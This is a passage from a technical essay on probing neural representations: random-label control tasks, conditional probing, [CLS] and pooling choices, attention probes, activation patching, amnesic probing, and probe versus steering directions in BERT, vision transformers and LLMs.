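Another control keeps BERT's vectors but replaces the label of each of the 15,552 sentences with the result of a coin toss. The chance that a hyperplane could separate these random labels perfectly is at most about 10^−3355, as calculated earlier. Logistic regression would classify at most about 59% of the training sentences correctly. This is more than half because fitting shifts the hyperplane slightly to suit each sentence's label.

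This control tests whether a probe can memorise individual examples. The counting argument already settles that for the BERT experiment, so the control is more useful for smaller datasets and for probes with hidden layers, where no simple formula gives the answer.

The researcher has to compare accuracy on the training sentences. Coin tosses for new sentences are unpredictable, so accuracy on held-out sentences would be about 50% however much the probe had memorised. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual reasoning test a random answer from A to D, and subtracts the probe's accuracy on these answers from its accuracy on the real ones. The paper scores its probes by cross-validation. If it also does so for the random answers, accuracy on them has to be near 25%, and the subtraction only measures how far the probe's accuracy on the real answers is above chance.

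### Arbitrary labels for words

Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by assigning random tags to words, so the labels also apply to new sentences. They gave each word one of 45 tags, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, and the word keeps its tag wherever it occurs. A probe can do no better than chance on words absent from training.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, selectivity was 26.0 points for the linear probe (97.2% minus 71.2%) and 4.5 for the neural network with one hidden layer (97.3% minus 92.8%). The network's extra 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task are therefore weak evidence about ELMo.

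On another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the network did slightly better with the random rule (93.0%) than with the real grammar (92.3%). Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting that randomly switches off parts of the input during training, did not reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 did help, cutting accuracy on random tags to 80.6% while accuracy on real tags stayed at 97.2%.

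For the BERT sentences, the equivalent control assigns the deciding adjectives to two classes at random. With three favourable and three unfavourable adjectives, there are nine other ways to split them evenly, and a researcher could try them all. Under the slot model, a probe would score perfectly on the training sentences for every split. Selectivity on those sentences would then be zero, and the perfect score on the real labels would not be evidence of sentiment.

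If probes trained on the baseline's arbitrary splits also reached about 95% on sentences with new animals and adverbs, a score that high would show only that a probe can recognise the adjectives. If they scored much lower, BERT's vectors would be easier to separate by sentiment than by an arbitrary split.

The first row of this table shows BERT's reported averages. The other rows are predictions, which assume that both adjective slots share one list.

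| Comparison | Training set | Baseline test | Unseen adjectives | New pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, real labels | 100% | 95% | 64% | 75% |
| Untrained BERT, real labels | About 100% | Unclear | 50% | Unclear |
| Word counts | 75% | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Word counts for each sentence | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| BERT, random label per sentence | At most 59% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| BERT, random label per adjective | About 100% | Unclear | 50% | Unclear |

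### An objection to control tasks

Li and colleagues compared ordinary probes with a method that uses GPT-2 itself as the classifier. This method trains a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the input, that makes the model output the right tag. They tested each method on real tags and on tags assigned to words at random, using both the trained GPT-2 and the copy with random weights.

| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, random tags |
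|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Neural network probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Trained prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

The two kinds of control give conflicting evidence about how much the prefix memorises. Having the lowest selectivity on the trained model suggests that it memorises the most, but it learns almost nothing from the model with random weights, which suggests that it memorises the least.

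Li and colleagues argue that control tasks rest on the false assumption that a representation can't contain random labels, and that any success must therefore come from the probe. If that were true, a probe would do equally well on the control task with any representation, but all three methods did much worse when the model's weights were random. Words are easier to recognise from trained vectors, which helps the probe because the control task requires recognising words.

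Hewitt and Liang note that the probe has to identify each word from its vector, and that some layers make this easier than others. The probe was slightly more accurate on real tags with ELMo's first layer than with its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from easier access to word identity.

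The objection shows that control accuracy doesn't measure only the probe's capacity, but it doesn't change how the control would work on the BERT sentences. If a probe separates arbitrary groups of adjectives as easily as real sentiment, its success could come from word identity alone, regardless of whether the probe or the representation makes that possible.

### Measuring what a representation adds

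Subtracting a baseline's accuracy from a probe's accuracy can also mislead. Suppose the word alone determines the part of speech 90% of the time, and a representation contains only the information needed for the other 10%. A probe on this representation would do worse than the word baseline, so the difference would be negative even though the representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

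Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe both. One probe receives the baseline vector B joined to the representation h, and another receives B joined to zeros. The result is

performance(B, h) − performance(B, 0).

Anything the probe can already read from B cancels out. If performance is measured by the probability the probes assign to the correct labels, the result estimates how many bits of usable information h adds to B for that type of probe.

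The baseline was each model's layer-0 word vectors. With simple subtraction, ELMo's first layer provided 0.20 bits about part of speech and its second layer 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent gap between the layers came from information that the word vectors already contained. In RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, part-of-speech information that was absent from the word vectors also lasted into much deeper layers than simple subtraction suggested. For sentiment, the two methods gave almost the same results.

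On the template sentences, a classifier using separate word counts for the two sentences would already get a perfect training score, so adding the [CLS] vector couldn't improve it. The earlier design with "is" and "is not" would suit conditional probing better. A linear classifier on word counts can't identify "not dirty" as favourable, so any improvement from adding the [CLS] vector would show that BERT had combined the negation with the adjective. Repeating the test with random weights would show whether BERT needed training to do this.

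Random-label controls and baseline controls are also mathematically related. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Zhu and Rudzicz showed in 2020 that selectivity and the information gained over a baseline have closely related estimation errors when both are measured in bits. Under idealised assumptions about the random labels, the two are equivalent.

### Matching the control to the data

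Random word labels suit data in which the word is the obvious shortcut, but other data have other shortcuts. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed two language models as they wrote out their reasoning step by step. They copied the vector at each step into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the vector by whether that run gave the correct answer. They trained linear probes to predict this label from the vector alone.

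Vectors from early in the reasoning produce correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers used two controls to test for this. One gives all vectors at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising positions. The other shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate but the labels no longer depend on the question.

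Fifty probes, one for each of 25 tasks in each of two models, were fitted and then tested on new questions. Each probe's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen successful vector above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so chance is 0.5. The average score was 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Selectivity against the shuffled labels was positive for all 50 probes, averaging 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen.

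The Qwen probe's success on a task about judging causes was marginal. It scored only 0.52, and its selectivity was 0.04 against the shuffled labels and slightly negative against the random position labels. Position explains only a small part of the other probes' results.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) studies labels that change step by step, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Its control swaps whole label sequences between inputs, which preserves the patterns within each sequence. Control accuracy on this odd-or-even task stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%.

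### When the model trained on the labels

All these comparisons assume that the labels did not influence the model's vectors. Fine-tuning breaks this assumption because it adjusts the model so that a linear classifier on its final representation labels the training examples correctly. If it succeeds on every example, the vectors that the classifier reads are linearly separable by definition, and a new probe that gets 100% on the same examples only confirms that the model fitted its training data.

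This applies to meaningless labels too. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that image classifiers perfectly learned random labels for the CIFAR10 training images, with unchanged training settings. These networks end in a linear classifier, so their final representations had become linearly separable by labels unrelated to the images.

The same networks have low training error with both real and random labels, but they have low error on new images only when trained with real labels. A perfect training score therefore doesn't show which kind of labels a network learned. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) revisits what this means for theories of learning.

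Cover's calculation doesn't help either, because it counts the labellings a hyperplane can produce for fixed points, and fine-tuning moves the points to suit the labels. If someone fine-tuned all 110 million of BERT's weights on coin-toss labels for the 15,552 sentences, the model might well learn them all. A probe would then find a separation that had a probability of 10^−3355 in the frozen model.

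Fine-tuning also affects the training examples more than other inputs. In *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that fine-tuning a simple linear network leaves its representation unchanged in any input direction absent from the training data. They also compared fine-tuning image models with training linear probes on the same models, frozen, using ten datasets. On new images similar to the training images, average accuracy was 85% with fine-tuning and 83% with a probe. On images of a different kind, it was 59% with fine-tuning and 66% with a probe. The training examples may therefore be separated much more cleanly than other inputs.

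Comparing two fine-tuned models can create a similar problem. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned on wrong answers had vectors almost linearly separable from those of its honest counterpart. The separation appeared within the first few layers in four of the five architectures tested, and the paper attributes it to the fine-tuning. A probe may therefore detect which model produced a vector, so its success doesn't show that either model represents honesty.

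To learn more from a fine-tuned model, researchers need examples that neither the model nor the probe has trained on. They can also fine-tune a second copy on arbitrary labels. Both copies may separate their training examples perfectly, but if the arbitrary labels were assigned to individual sentences, only the copy trained on real labels can beat chance on new sentences.

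## What can a probe on the [CLS] token miss?

The probes on BERT separated every training sentence, so Marion and colleagues never had to interpret a failure. A score of 50% would have had three possible explanations. Information about the property might be in other tokens' vectors but not in the [CLS] vector. The [CLS] vector might contain the information in a form that no hyperplane can separate, like the XOR labelling of the square. Or BERT might not have computed the property at all.

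A linear probe on [CLS] gives the same poor score in all three cases, so a researcher needs other probes to tell them apart.

| Possible explanation | Further probe | Cost in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Other tokens hold the information | Linear probes on those tokens, or an average with learned weights | Success doesn't show that the model gathered the information in one vector |
| [CLS] holds it in non-linear form | A small neural network on [CLS] | The network may do the computation itself, and it gives no single direction to study |
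| The model hasn't computed it | All of the above, which should all fail | No set of failed probes proves this |

### BERT's [CLS] vector as a sentence summary

In *Universal Text Representation from BERT*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested frozen BERT on SentEval, a collection of sentence tasks. They fitted logistic regression to the [CLS] vector and to the average of the token vectors, then averaged the results over layers. A score of 100 is the best result by any model in the study.

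| Type of task | [CLS] | Average of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity | 34.1 | 84.5 |
| Surface information | 45.6 | 78.9 |
| Entailment | 72.4 | 89.3 |
| Syntactic information | 78.2 | 86.0 |
| Semantic information | 90.3 | 93.7 |
| Text classification | 90.7 | 95.4 |
| All tasks | 68.6 | 88.0 |

The [CLS] vector loses little on text classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. It does much worse on surface information, such as sentence length and which of 1,000 words a sentence contains. In the template experiment, the probe only had to distinguish a handful of adjectives, so it could score perfectly even if the [CLS] vector loses most of the words in an ordinary sentence.

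On semantic similarity, averages of GloVe vectors scored 76.7, more than twice the [CLS] score. GloVe is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, whatever the context. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) also reports that GloVe averages beat BERT's sentence vectors on one similarity benchmark. These results support the BERT paper's warning about using the [CLS] vector without fine-tuning.

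### Similarity can hide what a probe would find

SentEval scores many of its similarity tasks by comparing vectors directly, without fitting a classifier, usually by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors). A poor score on such a task doesn't show that the information is missing from the vectors.

Suppose a vector's first coordinate encodes the object in a picture and its second encodes the artistic style. A cat in the style of Van Gogh is at (10, 1), a cat in the style of Kandinsky is at (10, −1), and a dog in the style of Van Gogh is at (−10, 1). The two cats have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and the two Van Gogh-style pictures have a cosine similarity of −0.98. A search for the nearest picture would always match objects and ignore style, but a linear probe could read the style perfectly from the second coordinate.

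In *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style*, University of Toronto researchers combined photographed objects with 1,000 artistic styles and took [CLS] vectors for the pictures from frozen vision transformers. They then checked how often a picture's nearest neighbour had the same style. Using cosine similarity on vectors from the late layers, this happened less than 1% of the time. When they used style labels to train a linear map from the vector's 768 numbers to 256 and compared the mapped vectors, the rate rose to about 88%.

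The probe didn't isolate style completely. With larger probes and deeper layers, a larger share of the mistakes were pictures of the same type of object as the original, so the probe still kept some information about the object.

*Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) questions the same use of cosine similarity for text. It compares averaged token vectors, [CLS] vectors and the vectors of randomly chosen tokens in BERT and three later models.

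### When the information is in other tokens

If a probe on [CLS] fails, the simplest next step is to fit the same kind of probe to the average of the other tokens' vectors. Averaging weights every token equally, which can hide information carried by only a few tokens, so a better test is to use a weighted average with learned weights.

*Beyond [cls]* (Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues, 2024) fits a linear classifier to a weighted average of an image model's patch vectors. The probe scores each patch with a learned linear function of its vector, then turns the scores into weights with softmax. For a model with 768 numbers per vector and 1,000 image categories, the classifier has 769,000 adjustable numbers, and the scoring function adds only 769.

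One of the models was a masked autoencoder (MAE), which receives only 25% of an image's patches during training and learns to reconstruct the pixels of the rest. As in BERT's hidden-word task, the training error depends only on the missing pieces, so nothing directly trains the final [CLS] vector. DINO and MoCo v3 learn to produce matching [CLS] vectors for different altered copies of the same image. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, for models of the same size.

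| Model | Does training use the final [CLS] vector? | Equal average | [CLS] | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | No | 65.8% | 67.8% | 71.6% |
| SimMIM (also reconstructs pixels) | No | 54.3% | 51.5% | 62.8% |
| DINO | Yes | 71.1% | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| MoCo v3 | Yes | 71.1% | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| MAE, fine-tuned to classify | Yes | 76.6% | 80.0% | 79.1% |

Learned weights help only when training doesn't use the final [CLS] vector, possibly because the [CLS] token then doesn't learn to attend selectively to patches. MAE's [CLS] token attends mostly to itself and divides the rest of its attention almost equally among the 196 patches. Fine-tuning made its attention to the patches more selective.

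The gap can be much larger when the categories differ in small details. On a dataset of bird species, MAE scored 45.8% with a [CLS] probe and 65.9% with learned weights, while SimMIM scored 17.9% and 61.8%. Someone who had tried only the [CLS] probe would have wrongly concluded that SimMIM's representations contain very little information about bird species.

*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) goes further, using 32 sets of learned weights in its standard probe. Accuracy on MAE rose from 67.7% with the [CLS] probe to 75.6%, but on DINOv3, a recent successor to DINO, it rose only from 84.0% to 84.4%. The extra parameters don't fully explain the gain on MAE, because a compressed version reached 70.3% with about 200,000 parameters, just over a quarter as many as the [CLS] probe has.

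Small differences in accuracy between probes can come from how the probes were fitted. In the same study, adding a linear map between the averaged patches and the linear classifier raised accuracy from 66.7% to 68.0%. A single linear map can compute anything that two in a row can, so this gain must come from the fitting. The 0.4-point difference on DINOv3 could have the same cause.

### What an attention probe gives up

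Probes that learn how much weight to give each token are usually called attention probes. The research group EleutherAI describes a version for language models in which the probe has several heads, and each head also learns a preference for earlier or later positions. On one group of datasets, a probe with eight heads mostly beat a linear probe on the averaged tokens, while a probe with one head had mixed results. Researchers can inspect the token weights and found, for example, that a probe trained to classify short biographies attended to words related to gender.

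However, an attention probe itself gathers information from across the tokens. On BERT's layer-0 vectors, where a probe on [CLS] scores 50%, it could classify all 15,552 template sentences correctly by giving more weight to later positions, like the attention head in the earlier example. This success would show only that the words are in the input.

The attention probe needs the same controls as any other probe, especially comparisons with layer 0 and with a model that has random weights. These controls test whether the trained model has done more than pass on the input words.

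For a safety filter, it doesn't matter whether the model or the probe gathers the information. Kramár and colleagues replaced the weighted average with the highest score of any token, so that thousands of harmless tokens in a long prompt don't dilute the score of a harmful passage.

### The training objective

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) trained one vision transformer to classify images from its [CLS] vector and another to classify them from the average of its patch vectors. They then fitted linear probes to individual patch vectors, using ten labelled images per category.

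In the model trained with [CLS], probes on single patches did poorly, even in the last layers. In the model trained by averaging the patch vectors, a probe on one patch from the last layer did about as well as a probe on all of them together. The difference arises because averaging sends the same error signal to every patch's final vector, so each one learns to represent the whole image. A classifier on [CLS] doesn't use the final patch vectors, so they can keep representing their own parts of the image. A probe on the wrong token could therefore fail on a model that classifies images very well.

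These two models differ in both how they pool and what they learn. *Representation by Design in Generation* (Wu, Wang and Wei, 2026) isolated the effect of the objective by comparing two diffusion transformers, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Both had a [CLS] token, the same architecture and a million training steps, but only one had a training objective for [CLS]. This objective uses two noisy versions of each image and trains the [CLS] vector from one to match the vector that a slowly updated copy of the model computes from the other.

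Linear probes on [CLS] scored 63.5% on ImageNet without the training objective on [CLS] and 72.9% with it. Chance is 0.1%, so a good deal of information reaches [CLS] even without that objective. Probes on the averaged patches also improved, from 60.0% to 70.1%. The [CLS] token gets its information about the image from the patches, so an objective on [CLS] trains the patch representations too.

BERT's next-sentence task directly trains the [CLS] token's output, but its successor RoBERTa dropped that task. A poor probe score on RoBERTa's first token would therefore be weak evidence about the rest of the model.

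Changing a model's training objective doesn't always change a probe's accuracy much. *Predict and Reconstruct* (Boukhari, 2026) compares two small text models, one trained to predict hidden words and the other trained to predict both hidden words and the internal vectors of hidden passages. The second model's sentence vectors were spread much more evenly, but probes for film-review sentiment scored almost the same on both models (68.7% and 67.6%).

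### Why the first token fails in GPT-style models

The first token in a GPT-style model can attend only to itself. If every text begins with the same start token, that token's vector is therefore the same for every text, at every layer. It is as uninformative as BERT's [CLS] token at layer 0, however much information about the passage later tokens' vectors contain. The natural counterpart of [CLS] is the last token, which can attend to everything before it.

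*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of pooling in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The test used 37,693 passages, most 300 to 500 tokens long, and 17 properties such as academic tone and toxicity. Each score is the probability that the probe ranks a random passage with the property above a random one without it, so chance is 0.5.

The first token scored 0.502, as expected. The last token scored 0.764, a randomly chosen token 0.765 and the plain average 0.770. The last token can attend to the whole passage, but it scored no better than a random one. The model is trained to predict the next word, which doesn't require a summary of the passage.

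The highest-scoring method, at 0.780, splits each passage into four equal segments, averages each segment, and then averages the four results. For a passage of 400 tokens, this equals the plain average, and for other lengths it is nearly the same, so the lead of 0.01 probably comes from some other difference in the implementation.

The benchmark's "CLS" strategy has the same formula as its first-token strategy, but it scored 0.663. A vector that is the same for every input can't produce that score, so the two strategies must have used different vectors. One may have read the start token and the other the first word of the passage. Either way, 0.663 doesn't measure how well a real [CLS] token would work.

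### When the information is there but not linear

If a small neural network succeeds on new examples where a linear probe on the same vector fails, the vector contains the information in non-linear form. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), which introduced MAE, reports a related result for a larger version of the model. A linear probe scored 73.5% on ImageNet, and accuracy rose to 79.1% when the researchers also trained the feed-forward half of the last layer. That half processes each token separately, so the improvement can't come from moving information between tokens. Training the whole last layer raised accuracy to 81.0%.

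Linear probes can therefore rank models differently from fine-tuning. In the table of image models, the [CLS] probe scored 75.1% on MoCo v3 and 67.8% on MAE. After full fine-tuning, models of this size reached 83.2% with MoCo v3 and 83.6% with MAE. The MAE paper also varied the depth of the decoder, which reconstructs the pixels and is used only in pretraining. Going from one layer to eight raised the linear probe's accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5%, while fine-tuned accuracy barely changed (84.8% and 84.9%). According to the paper, when the decoder is shallow, the model's own last layers specialise in reconstructing pixels, which fine-tuning can undo but a linear probe can't.

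But fine-tuning shows what the model can learn with more training, not what is already in its vectors.

The evidence for text is mixed. In one part of their study, which used averaged vectors, Ma and colleagues found no significant change on sentence tasks when they replaced logistic regression with a small network. Agarwal found that a small network beat the linear probe by at least 0.03 on toxicity and film-review sentiment in Llama and Gemma.

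A non-linear probe is harder to interpret than a linear one. A linear probe's weights form a single direction, which researchers can compare with other directions or add to the model's vectors. A probe with a hidden layer has no such direction. It also memorises arbitrary labels more easily, so it makes sense to start with very few hidden units and add more only if the probe fails.

### When every probe fails

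All the pooling methods failed on five properties in Agarwal's benchmark, including hedging (words such as "perhaps") and causation (words such as "because"). A reference method that weights tokens by their influence, calculated with the model's gradients, did no better. Agarwal concludes that the models' vectors at the chosen layer lack the information.

If the [CLS] token lacked the information, the probe should score around 0.5, but it averaged 0.39 for causation and 0.41 for hedging. With about 1,400 passages per property, a score of 0.39 is too low to be due to chance, so the low scores may have another explanation.

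For all five properties, the negative examples were copies of the positive ones with the telltale words removed or replaced. Each probe had about 1,100 training passages and vectors with thousands of entries, so it could memorise all the passages. If one version of a passage was in the training data and the other in the test data, a probe that had memorised the first would tend to give the second the same label, which is always wrong. If the benchmark split pairs this way, the scores would fall below 0.5 even if the vectors contained the information. Keeping both versions of a passage on the same side of the split would show whether this affected the scores.

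A probe can also miss information because of how it is fitted. A probe on the last token is a special case of EleutherAI's attention probe, with all the weight on the final position, so the best attention probe should fit the training data at least as well as a last-token probe. Yet on one group of datasets, attention probes had no clear advantage on test data, and changing only the fitting algorithm improved the probes on averaged tokens.

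Before concluding that a model lacks some information, a researcher should check that the same probe, trained on the same amount of data, can find something the vectors are known to contain. In the template sentences, for example, an attention probe should be able to identify the animal mentioned in the second sentence. If it can't, its failure on a harder property is not evidence that the model lacks that information.

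## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A vector can contain information that the rest of the model doesn't use. Suppose a vector's first two coordinates are both +1 for favourable sentences and −1 for unfavourable ones, but the later layers use only the first. A probe on the second coordinate would score 100%, yet changing that coordinate would never change the model's output.

BERT predicts hidden words without using the [CLS] vector from its last layer. Marion and colleagues' probe separated the training sentences perfectly at this layer, but replacing those sentences' [CLS] vectors with random numbers would not change BERT's word predictions. The same vector does determine BERT's answer in next-sentence prediction, so whether a model uses some information depends on which output we mean.

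At earlier layers, the [CLS] vector can affect other tokens through attention, so researchers have to test its influence by changing it.

### Activation patching in a model that counts

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a source input and saves one internal vector. The researcher then runs the model on a target input, replaces the vector at the same layer and position with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the output moves towards the one the source input produced, the vector influences the output.

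In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared patching with linear probes on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. They fine-tuned it to count the objects, from 1 to 10, in simple images, and it reached 100% accuracy on both training and test images. The objects were black squares that filled one patch and rectangles that filled three, so every patch token was either all object or all background.

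They made 100 images for each count and kept a quarter for testing. From each image they took the [CLS] token, one random object token and one random background token. They then fitted probes to predict the total count from each kind of token at each layer.

The patching experiments used pairs of images that were identical except that one lacked some of the objects. In the main example, one image has a square and a rectangle, and the other has only the square. The experiments patched vectors in both directions and measured the change in the model's preference between the answers "1" and "2".

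| Token | Test | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Probe accuracy | Low | Rising, but still imprecise | Above 90% |
| Object | Does patching change the answer? | Yes, if it adds or removes an object | Yes, even for the object in both images | No |
| [CLS] | Probe accuracy | Low | Rises above 90% | Above 90% |
| [CLS] | Does patching change the answer? | No | No | Yes |

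In the middle layers, a probe can read the count from the [CLS] token, but replacing that token's vector doesn't change the model's answer. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still writing information from the object tokens into [CLS]. Those tokens still belong to the target image, so what they add in later layers can outweigh the patched vector. The patch may still have shifted the model toward a different answer, but by too little to change its output.

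Object tokens can affect the model's answer even when a probe can't read the count from them accurately. When the researchers copied the square's middle-layer vector from the two-object image into the one-object image, the answer changed from 1 to 2, although the target image already had a square in that position. The square's vector must therefore contain something about the rest of the image.

Pairs with more objects suggest that this information is only partial. In one pair, the source image had a rectangle and three squares, and the target had only the rectangle. Patching the rectangle's vector raised the answer from 1 to 2, and adding one square's vector raised it to 3 at two of the layers. Patching the rectangle and any two squares never produced the source's count of 4. Each token seems to move the answer towards the source's count without specifying it.

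By the final layers, a probe can decode the object tokens well, but they no longer affect the answer. At the last layer this follows from the architecture, because a standard vision transformer's classifier reads only the [CLS] vector and no attention remains to move information there. The middle-layer results don't follow from the architecture, so they are stronger evidence that what a probe can decode can differ from what the model uses. Huang and Chang found the same patterns in 20 image pairs, though all of them came from one model and one artificial task.

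### Shuffling [CLS] vectors between images

*Lab Note*, an informal blog post from January 2026, examined whether ordinary image classifiers also ignore [CLS] until the late layers. It tested five pretrained vision transformers (ViT, DeiT, BEiT, DINOv2 and CLIP) on ImageNet photographs. The test shuffles the [CLS] vectors within a batch of 128 images at a chosen layer, so each image continues through the network with its own patch vectors and, almost always, another image's [CLS] vector.

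Probe accuracy on [CLS] rose gradually through the layers in all five models. Shuffling, however, didn't reduce the models' accuracy until the last layers.

Some models also classify from other tokens, which could hide the effect of shuffling. DeiT averages the predictions from [CLS] and an extra "distillation" token, and DINOv2's classifier receives both the [CLS] vector and the average of the patch vectors. The post therefore also reports results for these two models with the other sources switched off. For every model except CLIP, accuracy at the last layer fell to chance in at least one version of the test. This confirms that the shuffling works, so its lack of effect in earlier layers isn't a fault in the method.

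CLIP is an exception because the classifier in this experiment used only the average of CLIP's patch vectors. Shuffling [CLS] made little difference at any layer, yet a probe on the final [CLS] vector was more accurate than the classifier. The probe therefore read information from a vector that had no effect on the classifier's answer.

The experiment supports the claim that the models don't need the early information in [CLS], which is slightly weaker than the post's conclusion that they never use it. The patch vectors contain the same information, so later layers can collect it again after the shuffle. A model could normally use both sources and still classify correctly when one of them is wrong.

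### Removing a direction

Patching and shuffling replace the whole vector, including everything unrelated to the property of interest. A more targeted test removes only the direction that a probe found. If w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the new vector is

h − (w·h)w.

The probe now gives every input the same score, but a second probe fitted to the new vectors may still find the property in another direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore repeatedly fitted a probe and removed its directions, until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common class. They then measured how well the model still did its usual task. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

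The researchers applied this to bert-base-uncased, the model in the sentiment experiment, with word prediction as the task. For the results in the table, the input included the words BERT had to predict, and they changed only the final vectors, which have 768 dimensions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
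|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

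Probes found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common class. But removing this information didn't hurt word prediction. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy didn't correlate with how much removing the property hurt prediction. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

The method's weakness is that it removes too many directions. Taking away 738 of 768 dimensions destroys nearly everything in the vector, whatever the property. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. With the 45 parts of speech, for example, accuracy fell to 14.6% after the targeted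 removal and to 4.9% after the random one, so the drop after targeted removal isn't evidence that BERT uses parts of speech.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues got clearer results with two methods that remove at most one direction per class. Mean projection removes the differences between the classes' average vectors, and LEACE, a related method, provably removes all linear information about the property. With mean projection, accuracy on the same property fell to 65.4%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 93.9%.

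For a property with two classes, such as sentiment, mean projection removes just one direction. The two classes then have the same average, so no hyperplane can separate them. Removing a single direction from BERT's [CLS] vectors would therefore end the perfect separation of the template sentences while changing little else in the vectors.

Later layers can also undo a removal. When Elazar and colleagues removed linear information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The later layers can presumably turn the remaining nonlinear information back into linear form. The researchers left the [CLS] vector unchanged, so their results don't show whether BERT uses anything in it.

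Some researchers test only properties that a probe can find, reasoning that a model can't use information that isn't there. That would be a mistake in the counting model, where probes decode the middle-layer object tokens poorly even though those tokens affect the model's answer.

Barez and colleagues note that removing information shows how the model performs without it, while patching in information from another input shows whether that information is enough to produce the behaviour.

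### The best direction for reading may not be the best for changing

Even if a model uses a property, the probe's weights may point in a different direction from the one that influences the output. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector is s + n and the second is n, where s is +1 or −1 for sentiment and n is unrelated noise. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which gives s exactly, so its weights are (1, −1). But a change of sentiment moves the vector only along (1, 0). The probe uses the second coordinate to cancel the noise, even though that coordinate contains no information about sentiment. Moving the vector along (1, −1) would change the noise coordinate as much as the first one.

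Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Steering means adding a direction to a model's vectors to change its output. They compared directions of the form

(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average vectors of the two classes, Σ describes how the vectors vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that cancels noise, as in the example. A very large λ gives the plain difference between the averages. To make the comparison fair, they steered each direction just hard enough to cause the same change in the model's predictions on unrelated text.

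For both truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference between the averages than the best probes were. This held in all three models, and repeating the test at ten depths gave the same result in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, concept and depth. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference between the averages. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect. A probe direction can therefore work for steering, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether it will.

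How the probe is fitted matters too. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied linear regression probes, which predict a number instead of a class. If we describe the vectors by uncorrelated directions, the probe's weight on each direction is

covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n),

where λ is the penalty on large weights and n is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has a covariance of 1 and a variance of 2, and another has a covariance of only 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the faint direction dominates. If λ/n is 0.1, they are 0.48 and 0.01.

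The researchers fitted such probes to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's vectors. They then copied the component along the probe's direction from one person's vector into another's, to see whether the model's guess moved to the first person's decade of birth. With an unpenalised probe, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With the best penalty, it was 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained specifically to change the output.

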